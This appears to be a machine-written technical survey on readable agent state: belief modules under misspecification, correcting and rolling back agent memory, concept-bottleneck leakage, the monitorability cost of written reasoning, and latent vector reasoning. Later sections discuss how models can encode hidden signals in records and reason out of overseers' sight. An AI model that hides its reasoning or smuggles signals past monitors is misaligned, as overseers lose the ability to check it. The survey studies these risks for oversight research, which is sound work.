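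4. Apply the mechanism entries to the same starting facts and actions, and compare the prediction with the result.

The entry in this example is wrong, because only reaching the surface refills the tank. The agent might never find out, since its rule is good and it normally continues to the surface. If the test stops the submarine halfway, the real oxygen keeps falling while the model predicts that it will rise. An agent can act correctly with a false explanation of why the action works, because the rule and the mechanism are separate entries and the score depends directly only on the rule. The error becomes dangerous when someone uses the explanation to predict behaviour in a new situation, or when a planner relies on it.

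During training, Shindo and colleagues accept a change if it improves the score, the answers to questions about the game or the predictions, as long as it doesn't make the others much worse. A correction to a mechanism can therefore be accepted before it earns any points. They compared the result with a similar symbolic agent trained on score alone:

| Game | Score, trained on score alone | Score, full method | Questions answered with supporting evidence | Predictions correct after changed actions |
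|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 96,800 | 104,010 | 95% | 61% |
| Seaquest | 8,442 | 11,716 | 73% | 55% |
| King Kong | 1,426 | 2,726 | 86% | 38% |

In King Kong, the agent outscored every other method tested and answered most questions about the game correctly, but it usually mispredicted what would happen after a changed action. An auditor who only asked it questions would have overestimated how well its model matched the game. Its predictions were still much better than those of a decision tree trained on the same data, which got 14% right in King Kong and 21% in Kangaroo.

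The explicit model also seemed to help when the game changed. After the researchers made oxygen run out faster in Seaquest, the agent kept 65% of its original score and recovered to 90% with more play. A standard neural agent kept 46% and recovered to 60%. They didn't run this test on the symbolic agent trained on score alone, so the advantage may come from having rules rather than from checking mechanisms.

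Saving and replaying is easy in a game, but an agent that books travel can't rewind a real booking site to see what would have happened if it had pressed a different button. The same test would need a simulator or a resettable copy of the site.

### When the true state isn't on the list

Both approaches start from a vocabulary that people wrote, which may not fit the world an agent works in. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* examines this problem through the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. The opposite assumption, *realizability*, is that the agent initially gives the true environment a nonzero probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an ideal Bayesian agent can keep its prediction errors bounded without this assumption, but that existing proofs that it acts well depend on it.

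Leaving a state out of a belief module does more damage than leaving a slot out of a dialogue system, which only creates a gap. The module's probabilities have to add up to one, so the remaining states get the share that should have gone to the missing one.

Suppose a module tracks whether a hotel chain's booking system is working. The module's designers listed two states, "working", in which the system accepts 80% of requests, and "failing", in which it accepts 20%. The module initially assigns each state a probability of 50%. In fact, the system accepts every request except those for step-free rooms, which make up 40% of the total. The module's only input is whether each request was accepted or refused.

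After 20 requests, the agent has received 12 acceptances and 8 refusals. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of "working" by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each refusal divides them by 4. The odds are therefore 4¹² / 4⁸ = 256 to 1, so the module gives "working" a probability of 99.6%. After 100 requests in the same proportions, the odds are about a trillion to one. The agent will treat each refusal as bad luck and keep trying to book a room for the traveller who can't manage stairs, even though that traveller will never get it.

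The Belief-State Engine wouldn't detect this, because it alerts an operator only when an observation is impossible in every listed state, and an acceptance or a refusal is possible in both states.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that collecting more data doesn't help, because the probabilities settle on whichever listed option is closest to the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes how the calculation can give one option almost all the probability even when two are equally bad. For example, if the booking system accepted exactly half of all requests, chance could easily produce 55 acceptances in 100, and the odds would then be about a million to one in favor of "working".

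The same thing happens outside toy examples. In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, neuroscientists removed the true model from a set of candidate brain circuits. The probability then concentrated on one or two of the remaining candidates instead of spreading evenly. These tended to resemble the missing model, and the candidates ruled out were mostly the least similar to it, so the result was still somewhat informative. An overseer could reasonably trust such a module more when it rules out a candidate than when it settles on one.

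### Slower updates, better checks and open-ended beliefs

One remedy is to make each piece of evidence count for less. Jewson reviews methods that do this by raising the likelihood to a power w below 1. With w = ¼, the odds after 20 requests are 4 to 1 instead of 256 to 1, so the module gives "working" a probability of 80% instead of 99.6%. But a fixed discount only delays the false certainty, since the probability still reaches 99.9% after 100 requests.

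Checking whether *any* listed state explains the evidence works better here. If the system were "working", the chance of 8 or more refusals in 20 requests would be about 3%, which is suspicious. The chance of 40 or more in 100 would be about four in a million, and software could raise an alarm long before that point. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies a similar idea to a robot arm that infers a person's goals from demonstrations and physical corrections. The robot measures how well its listed goals explain what the person did, and learns less when the fit is poor. Experiments in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) found that this greatly reduced mistaken learning from irrelevant corrections without spoiling learning from relevant ones, although the robot still couldn't identify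 the missing goal.

Designers can also add a state for "something else". If its probability started at 5% and it made acceptance and refusal equally likely, its probability would reach 36% after 20 requests and 99.8% after 100. Somebody would then have to find out what the something else was. Deciding what an unknown state should predict is also much harder when observations are richer than yes or no. A check like this can't detect anything the observations leave out. If the software that reads a game's screen misses an object, the object will be absent from both the prediction and the result, and the two may agree.

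Another option is to give up the fixed list. In *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), one language model maintains the belief as short plain-text claims, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model acts on these claims and the latest observation, without the full history. The belief can include claims that nobody foresaw, such as "the site refuses step-free rooms: probable". The designers did specify general topics for the claims, such as the agent's location and what it carries, but they report that removing these topics lowered performance only slightly.

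On three sets of text-adventure games, a small model trained this way succeeded 79% of the time, against 74% for the best alternative. With only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", success fell to 65%, so the agent seems to use the information in the intermediate labels. Replacing the claims with an ordinary summary lowered success to 45%, but the model that wrote the summary wasn't trained for the job. The fairer comparison is with labelled claims from an equally untrained model, which gave 57% success.

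The labels weren't very accurate. Singh and colleagues turned them into probabilities and scored them against another model's judgement of which claims were true. The average squared error fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over the first 14 steps, but answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. Their conversion counts "unknown" as a probability of zero, which probably makes the labels look worse than they are. Even so, an overseer who read "almost certain" next to a claim would have no formula to check it against, and the method doesn't require the probabilities of competing claims to add up to one.

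## Correcting a wrong state and undoing its effects

An overseer who knows that an agent's belief is wrong still has to put it right, which usually takes more than changing one entry. Suppose the traveller has asked for the north, but the agent's memory still has "area: centre". From that entry the agent has drawn up a shortlist, written a trip summary, booked a central hotel and emailed its address to the traveller's colleague. A full correction has six steps:

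1. *Find the wrong entry.* Somebody has to notice that the area is wrong, and not just the choice of hotel.
2. *Trace its source.* The entry came from the traveller's first message, before the change of mind.
3. *Change it.* The area becomes "north", with the second message as evidence.
4. *Find what the agent derived from it.* The shortlist and the summary both assume the centre.
5. *Make sure the next action uses the new value.* The next search should cover the north.
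6. *Undo what the agent has already done.* It cancels the room and sends the colleague a new address.

Someone who stops after the third step leaves "centre" in the transcript, the summary and the shortlist. A value that has been replaced can also still influence a model through its activations.

### Why the old value comes back

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, planted an outdated answer to each of 190 questions in four memory systems, then added a verified correction. Where a system had stored the old answer only once, the agent never gave it after the correction, even if the system had retrieved it six times. Where the system had also written a new note after each retrieval, the agent gave the old answer in 19.5% to 23.2% of cases. The six notes all came from one source, but they filled places in the search results as if they were separate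 evidence. Over 30 more searches, with nothing new written, their share of the results hardly fell. Because the old answers were planted, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

A filter that admitted one record per source, blocked outdated records and favoured verified facts raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with one model. But when the correction was missing or unreliable, the filter lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, because it withheld the old evidence and had nothing reliable to replace it with.

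Copies of a wrong entry resemble it, but entries derived from it may not. The shortlist of hotels, for example, may not contain the word "centre". *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) lists re-checking dependent entries as one condition for a correct memory, but existing systems often don't do it. *MemDerive* (2026) found that they updated 82.4% of answers when a new record stated the change, but only 41.1% when the change followed from something else.

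Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, corrected an original record in six memory systems and found that between 94% and 99.6% of later actions still used invalidated information. Their method withdraws everything derived from the wrong record, rebuilds what it can, and restores an item only after it passes a check. If the provenance links are complete, this stops all use of outdated items by design. After corrections, however, the method restored only 45% of the items it might have repaired on one benchmark and 33% on the other. When even 1% of the links were missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link can hide everything further down the chain.

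Noticing that a derived entry is out of date is also a different skill from working out its new value. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, separate the two with a simple identity:

share of changed entries now right = (1 − m) × r + m × a

Here m is the share of changes that the memory misses, r is the share of detected entries that it works out correctly, and a is the share of missed entries that are right anyway. In one test, the user made changes such as redefining who counted as an important contact. A memory that detected none of the changes got 7.5% of the affected entries right, while one that detected nearly all of them and used its language model to derive the entries again got 6.7%.

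The four open models tested each rederived at most 25% of such entries correctly, while exact calculation by software got at least 91% right. If a memory misses a tenth of changes and a is 0.08, raising r from 0.25 to 0.91 increases the total from 23% to 83%. The open models were small, and a Claude model that saw every relevant record was nearly as accurate as exact calculation. For simple rules over structured records, though, it seems safer to leave recalculation to ordinary software.

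### MemTxn: an update as a transaction

Databases avoid half-finished changes by grouping them into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, applied the idea to agent memory in July 2026. Software outside the language model handles each update:

1. An extractor proposes a value, with a supporting quotation, its source and the time.
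2. The software checks that nothing is missing, that the quotation appears in the source, and that every word of the value appears in the quotation in the same order.
3. If the proposal passes, the software adds it as a new version, linked to the old one, and marks it as active. Otherwise the memory stays as it was.
4. If versions conflict, the model that answers the user receives only the latest.

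If the traveller says "Please look in the north instead", the value "north" passes the test and "not north" fails. Because the test compares only words, "north" would also pass if the traveller had said "I don't want the north", and "centre" would fail if the traveller had said "downtown".

In an audit, the test accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 altered ones, while the best alternative accepted 49 of the altered values. The alterations were added negations, substituted words and changes of order. The test is designed to reject exactly these alterations, so its perfect score mainly confirms that it works as specified.

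Before making a change, the software saves a list of which version of every fact is active, and after a fault it restores the whole list. Undoing only the entry the update was meant to change can leave a mixture of old and new records, because one update may change several. Cui and colleagues injected lasting faults into memories built from 68 conversation histories. In the hardest setting, with 64 active facts and 16 of them affected, full restoration succeeded in all 272 runs. Undoing a single entry failed in all 136 runs where the software had saved only part of the update or the event log disagreed with the memory.

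The wording test needs no extra call to a language model, and the model's input for each question is about as long as with an ordinary search. Saving and restoring take longer as the number of active facts grows. The search for conflicts compares candidates in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates.

MemTxn doesn't guarantee that a source is true, and something else has to detect the fault and start the recovery. An entry of "centre", quoted correctly from the traveller's first message, would raise no alarm. The old versions that MemTxn keeps are useful to investigators and to anyone who later finds that an update was a mistake. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) found that a memory that kept the values it replaced could recover from all the errors it had committed, while one that overwrote them recovered from none.

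### StateWise: checking the records behind an action

MemTxn checks a record when it enters the memory. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, describe a system from October 2026 that checks records when the agent is about to rely on them. For the hotel, it would go like this:

1. The agent proposes to book a central hotel.
2. StateWise removes or changes one related record at a time and has the agent plan again. If changing the area changes the booking, the agent was relying on that record. This amounts to a test of causal use before the action.
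3. It checks the records that matter. It can look up a fact such as whether the hotel has a lift, but it has to ask the traveller about the area.
4. It replaces a wrong value, keeps the old one with the evidence against it, and leaves records outside the correction's scope alone.
5. The agent plans again, and a separate check examines the new action. If a necessary fact remains unsettled, the agent stops.

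Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks. In some, the right response was to stop. They changed one record in the agent's memory and kept everything else the same:

| Record the task depended on | Correct and safe | Took an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the bad record prevented most of the harm but left the agent without a fact it needed. Requiring approval for each action prevented all of the harm, but only 36% of the tasks were completed correctly, since refusing an action doesn't repair the belief behind it. StateWise did better than an agent with a correct record, so some of its advantage must come from the extra checks and questions rather than the repair.

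On a second set of tasks with wrong records, StateWise got 88.7% right. On a third set, where the value was correct but its date, source or supporting context was faulty, it got 88.0% right. Peng and colleagues do not separately report how often StateWise replaces a correct value with a wrong one, which an overseer would want to know before letting it edit records unattended. Each case had one planted error, and simulated developers answered the questions.

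The repairs lasted into later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers wiped the conversation and workspace after each task and kept only the memory. When the agent had a chance to repair the record in the first task, it got 92.7% of the later tasks right, compared with 91.7% when the record had been correct from the start and 1.0% when the wrong record stayed.

### Correcting a model that has no record

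Without a record, the simplest correction is to tell the model, "No, the north." This may well fix the next search, but the correction lasts only while the message stays in the context window, alongside the earlier request for the centre. If the agent has a memory, a correction made only in conversation leaves the stored value unchanged, as Peng and colleagues point out, and the next task can start from the wrong value again.

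The other route is to edit the weights. This makes little sense for correcting one traveller's hotel, but it matters when a model has absorbed outdated information in training. Zhao and colleagues tried it on a tool-using model that also had stored notes. Editing only the weights raised the suppression of invalidated material from 8.7% to 85.7%, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information because the notes remained. Repairing only the notes reduced those actions to zero but left suppression in the weights at 12.5%. Doing both reduced the actions to zero and raised suppression to 86.4%. Full retraining, with more than eight times the computing, raised suppression to only 91.8%. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion has to remain meaningful after a memory has passed into a model's parameters, and these results suggest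 that this is hard to achieve.

The routes also leave an overseer with different things to check:

| Correction | What an overseer can verify afterwards | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the fact | The model received the message, and its next action fits | Whether the correction will last |
| Editing a record | The new value, its source and what it replaced, if the system keeps them | Whether copies survive, and whether the agent uses the record |
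| Withdrawing derived entries | Which entries the system withdrew, rebuilt or left out | Whether the provenance links were complete |
| Restoring a saved memory | Every active entry matches the saved one | Whether the saved entries were true |
| Editing weights | Answers to the questions somebody thought to test | Everything else the edit changed or missed |

An overseer can test whether an edited record causally affects the agent's behavior, but has no equally direct test for an edit to the weights, because the weights don't store the fact in a single entry.

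### Taking back what the agent did

Changing the area to "north" in the agent's state doesn't cancel the central hotel it has already booked. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs from the changes it has made to the world, and classifies actions by whether they can be reversed. The search changed nothing, so there is nothing to undo. The booking has a *compensating action*, a cancellation, though the hotel may keep a fee. The email can't be unsent, so the agent can only send another to correct it.

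In the 1980s, database designers worked out how to pair each step of a long process with a compensating step, and to run the compensating steps in reverse order after a failure. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that determines the recovery steps before an agent acts, so that whoever approves the action can inspect them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way to declare how reversible a tool call is, and explicitly covers calls that disclose information.

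Restoring the agent to an earlier point can cause new errors. If its memory goes back to before the hotel booking, it may book a second room. The ACRFence system logs irreversible effects so that a restored agent doesn't blindly repeat them. Conversely, if software resets a test environment but the agent keeps its note that the hotel is booked, the note becomes false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns about such stale notes. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a memory of what the agent tried before.

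This works only as far as the software controls the environment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems, including ACRFence, and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. They recommend linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Someone who noticed that the area was wrong could then list the bookings and emails that depended on it.

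### When people do the correcting

Programs made nearly all of the repairs described so far. The evidence about people is thin.

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) is an early tool that let users edit, hide, delete or summarise pieces of a chatbot's memory and move them between conversations. It was a design experiment, and the researchers left user studies for later.

In *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 12 people used a tool to fit new information into existing lists, including one like an assistant's memory. Half of them first looked for the entries the new information would affect and then handled them one by one, although the tool could also revise the whole list at once. Participants didn't report a significantly higher workload with the tool than with a more automated editor.

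The largest study is from November 2026. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, gave 132 people four coding sessions with an agent and one of three kinds of memory:

| Kind of memory | Times people looked at it | Times they acted on it | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a summary to read | 7.3 | under 1 | 47.7% |
| A text file they could edit | 8.7 | under 1 | 51.1% |
| MemoSync, in which the agent proposes entries and shows which ones it uses | 70.3 | 25.3 | 59.8% |

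The counts are averages over all four sessions. People with the text file could edit anything in it but almost never did, and they had the least accurate idea of what the agent remembered. An exploratory analysis suggested that knowing what was in memory mattered more than being able to change it, so the difficulty seems to lie in the first of the six steps. The study detected no increase in the workload that people using MemoSync reported.

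The 25 actions include approving entries that the agent had proposed, so fewer than 25 were corrections. The questionnaire was also a rather generous measure of what people knew, because the agent had fully stored every item on it. Someone who always answered "fully remembered" would have scored perfectly on content, although attention checks should have caught people who weren't reading.

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One had previously kept a memory file of more than 2,000 lines, which was almost impossible to review in full. Another left the agent working and came back to a warning that the agent had ignored a stored instruction, which the developer would otherwise have missed. Six developers let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on. That is reasonable if the warnings are reliable. But the agent proposes which memories to use, and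 a person who relies on its selection may not look at the rest.

Ordinary users may need more help than developers. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports interviews with 18 users, many of whom only partly understood how an assistant's memory worked, though they wanted to review, edit and delete entries. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, tested rules that keep chosen kinds of information out of memory. Their 15 participants found this more usable and trustworthy than deleting entries afterwards. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators could require memory that users can inspect and edit, with easy-to-find controls. The MemoSync results suggest that an edit button alone wouldn't achieve much.

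None of these studies planted a false entry in a working agent's memory and measured whether a person could find it, repair everything derived from it, and deal with the actions the agent had already taken.

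## What readable state costs in capability

Provenance links, saved versions and checks make an agent's record easier to repair, but they also have drawbacks. A readable record has four kinds, and an agent's overall success rate combines their effects.

- *Computation and delay.* Something has to write the record, store it and read it back. The prompted dialogue trackers that Dokme and Heck tested added about a second to each search.
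- *Lost information.* A traveller writes, "Somewhere quiet in the north, but my mother has to be able to walk to the station." The slots hold "area: north", and most of the request is gone.
- *Labour.* People have to choose the fields, label examples and revise both when the business changes.
- *Spoiled or refused tasks.* If the record wrongly shows a hotel as booked, an agent that obeys the record won't book one.

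Reducing one drawback of readable state often increases another. Adding a field for walking distance would preserve more of the traveller's request, but somebody has to design the field, and it adds another value that can be wrong.

### Forcing an answer through named concepts

Some of the clearest measurements of the capability lost when a readable state omits information come from image classifiers rather than agents. A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network in two parts. The first part, g, turns an input x into a short list of named concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second, f, computes the answer from that list alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). The list is like a state register, and f is like an agent without access to the transcript.

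*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this by grading arthritis in knee X-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and by identifying which of 200 bird species a photograph showed using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Model | X-ray error, on a scale from 0 to 3 | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also learns to output the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |
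| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, g trained first and f on its output | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, each part trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, it reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points.

The network in the second row outputs the concepts but doesn't have to use them, and it made the fewest mistakes on birds. Making the concepts readable therefore didn't reduce accuracy there. Requiring the answer to depend on the concepts reduced accuracy, but it also lets a person correct the answer by editing a concept.

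In simulated corrections, replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts with the radiologists' values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, it took several groups of corrections to make a large difference. The X-ray model with separately trained parts did slightly worse than the other bottlenecks when nobody intervened, but did best when all ten concepts were corrected. The right design therefore depends on how often someone will make corrections.

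Labelling the concepts took extra work, but on X-rays a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. The concepts also made the bird models less dependent on the background. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different one for testing, the standard network got 63% wrong and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong.

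### When a field holds more than its label

One of the X-ray models got slightly worse when people replaced its concept values with their own. Its training had put much more weight on the final grade than on the concepts, so its concepts matched their labels less well.

A related problem is that a learned concept is often a decimal rather than a yes or no, so it can carry extra information. Suppose a travel agent's network has a field called "needs parking", and anything above 0.5 reads as yes. In training, the network might learn to use 0.95 for families who need parking and 0.75 for business travellers who need it, because the difference helps it choose a hotel. A person reading the field sees "yes" both times. If they raise a business traveller's 0.75 to 0.95, the agent may start looking for family hotels.

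*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) describes leakage as unintended information that a model encodes in its concepts beyond their intended meaning. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model raises its score for the correct class, "male", by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage can be hard to detect because it doesn't directly hurt performance, and even an accurate concept can leak.

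*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the answer as

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's version of it, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the parking example, the decimal reveals more about the right hotel than a truthful yes or no would. A field can also leak information about other fields, as the parking field does if the register has a separate entry for the type of traveller.

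*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage about the answer in four designs, with one training run each. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052. A design that stores concepts as richer embeddings scored 0.098, and one that stores them probabilistically scored 0.108. The fourth had the lowest score, 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean that the record is faithful or that the model isn't using it, so an auditor would also need to test whether the answer causally depends on the record.

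Designers can remove the room for extra information by rounding each concept to yes or no before the answer stage, but this also discards any genuine uncertainty. They can also penalise extra information during training. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained this way improved steadily as simulated users corrected more bird attributes, and they were more accurate overall than the other bottleneck models tested. Reducing leakage therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy, at least compared with other bottlenecks.

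A concept that nobody listed is the harder problem. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the choice of concepts fundamentally limits how far a better design can ease the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Some designs therefore let the answer stage see the raw input too, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing this bypass can substantially reduce performance. Dialogue systems that read both the slots and the conversation have the same bypass. It lets them handle the request about the traveller's mother, but it also means that editing a slot may not change the booking.

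A register made of words such as "north" leaves less room for hidden signals than a list of decimals. Some risk probably remains, because a model that writes notes for itself and is trained only on whether it finishes the task could come to use a phrase in a way its readers don't.

### The monitorability tax

Reasoning text needs no schema, so its main drawback is the computation it takes. OpenAI found in its 2025 study that a smaller model reasoning at higher effort can match a larger model at low effort, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation to do this, and OpenAI calls the extra computation the *monitorability tax*.

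The extra computation needed to replace a large model with a smaller one that writes more tokens depends on the models' sizes and how many tokens each needs. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with 100 billion parameters answers after 500 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 5,000 tokens to do as well. The smaller model uses a fifth of the computation per token but produces ten times as many tokens, so it uses twice as much computation in total. Even if it produces tokens three times as fast, the user waits more than three times as long. If it needed only 2,500 tokens, both models would use the same amount of computation.

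OpenAI found that larger models have more control over their reasoning text, and that models have less control when they reason for longer. A small model reasoning at length should therefore be less able to keep something out of its text, which is another reason to consider the swap.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that letting a model write more text during reinforcement learning may limit gains in monitorability even when it improves performance. It also found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks. Using a smaller model instead isn't possible when a task needs the largest model at full effort, which is where the swap would matter most.

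### Reasoning in vectors

Developers can avoid much of the cost of written reasoning by not writing it. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its final hidden state back in at the first layer, instead of first turning it into a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ)  and  eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where x is the prompt, F is the network, hₜ is the hidden state after t steps, and g passes it back as the next input, sometimes with a learned adjustment. After a fixed number of steps, the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

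The best-known early version of latent reasoning is Coconut (2024), which starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors during training. CODI (2025) trains a model to compress a written explanation into vectors. Vectors are appealing partly because they are faster and partly because they can hold things a single word can't. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that latent reasoning allows more efficient parallel computation than step-by-step text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) points out the drawback that people can no longer read the intermediate steps.

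In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) compared several methods on school arithmetic problems, including their own, FLaRe, which refines random numbers into eight vectors. They also tested whether the model used its reasoning to produce its answer. They changed one number in a question so that the answer changed, then inserted the model's reasoning for the altered question into its run on the original. If the model was using its reasoning, it should have given the altered question's answer.

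| Method | Speed, relative to written reasoning | Accuracy, relative to written reasoning | Answers that followed the inserted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 1.0× | 100% | 97% |
| Coconut | 2.6× | 61% | 7% |
| CODI | 2.0× | 94% | 32% |
| PCCoT, which updates its vectors together | 3.9× | 91% | 28% |
| FLaRe | 3.9× | 97% | 37% |

FLaRe answered almost four times as fast as written reasoning and lost little accuracy in this test. It lost more on the largest model tested, with 3 billion parameters, where it got 65.2% of the standard problems right, against 72.4% for written reasoning. It also did 7 to 11 points worse on a set in which nearly half of the questions contain irrelevant numbers. But on the easiest set, three latent methods, including FLaRe, slightly beat written reasoning on the 3-billion-parameter model.

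The last column of the table needs careful reading because the altered questions were sometimes too hard for the models, which then reasoned badly. Ouali and colleagues found that, among only the pairs FLaRe could answer correctly, 76% of its answers followed the inserted vectors, down from 91% before a final round of training. That round improved FLaRe's accuracy but seems to have made its answers depend less on its reasoning.

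FLaRe also has a decoder that turns its vectors into written steps. For 49% of questions, the decoded steps contained every expected intermediate result in order. The figure was 8% to 39% for the other methods, whose vectors had to be read without a dedicated decoder. An overseer using FLaRe would get a usable translation about half the time, and running the decoder would use up some of the time FLaRe saves.

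### Are deployed models doing this?

These experiments used small models on arithmetic, and a leading model that reasoned entirely in vectors would be a much bigger step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has caused the most alarm. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a September report in The Information, based on an anonymous source, that Astra uses *recurrent depth*. A model with recurrent depth runs its activations through some of the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before producing each token. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

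Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which implies that it still has to write down much of its reasoning. He didn't deny that it uses recurrence. Astra still produces reasoning text, so it isn't a fully latent reasoner. But depth offers limited reassurance, because it measures how many sequential steps a network can do, not how much each step accomplishes. 凤凰网科技 reported that Astra can solve hard mathematics problems without written working.

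The experts AISI interviewed for its May 2026 study disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become the dominant approach. The commercial case that it will is fairly strong. Plain English is an inefficient way for a model to pass information to itself, and Hashim notes that recurrence lets a developer get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A company that refuses to use recurrence may fall behind one that does.

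One argument against latent methods is that written reasoning was still the most accurate method on most of the tests above. Most latent methods also learn from written reasoning, so they still need it. Several fix the amount of thinking in advance, whereas a model that reasons in writing can continue for as long as a problem requires. Developers also want readable reasoning for their own purposes, including finding out why a model failed.

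Those technical objections apply less to recurrent depth, which doesn't need written reasoning as training material and can vary the number of loops. Models therefore seem more likely to need gradually less written reasoning than to stop using it suddenly. A gradual change would also be easier to miss. UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on.

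### When is a record worth its cost?

A simple rule puts the four costs on one scale. A record is worth having when the expected harm it averts is greater than its running cost plus the expected harm from its own errors:

p × c × L > k + e × H

Here p is the share of tasks that would fail without the record, c is the share of those failures that the record prevents, and L is the harm from each one. The running cost of the record per task, including a share of the labour, is k. The record also causes a share e of tasks to fail because it is wrong or incomplete, and each of those failures does harm H.

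In this example, which uses invented figures, a travel company handles 100,000 bookings a year. Without a record, its agent books the wrong hotel 2% of the time, and each mistake costs £100. A record would prevent 60% of these mistakes. Computing for the record costs £0.05 per booking, and designing and maintaining its schema costs £20,000 a year, or £0.20 per booking. The record also causes mistakes in 0.3% of bookings, at £100 each, which adds £0.30 per booking.

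| Situation | Harm averted per booking | Cost per booking | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £1.20 | £0.55 | Yes |
| The agent fails only 0.5% of the time | £0.30 | £0.55 | No |
| The same, and the record's errors also fall to a quarter | £0.30 | £0.33 | No, narrowly |
| The original agent, but only 10,000 bookings a year | £1.20 | £2.35 | No |
| The agent fails 0.1% of the time, but each failure costs £10,000 | £6.00 | £0.55 | Yes |

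With the original costs, the record is no longer worth keeping when the failure rate drops below about 0.9%. Better models will therefore make some records uneconomic, even if the records improve too, because the schema costs the same to maintain however rarely the agent fails. The airline tests showed a similar pattern, with a gate helping the weaker model but making no clear difference to the stronger one. In the last row, the record is still worth keeping even though failures are rare, because each failure is so expensive.

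The hardest number to find is c, at least where the record works by helping a person catch failures, because hardly anyone has measured that effect. The failure rate is also hard to estimate when it is low. If 1,000 independent test bookings all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If each failure costs £10,000, a record might be preventing as much as £18 of harm per booking, so 1,000 successful tests are not enough to justify removing it.
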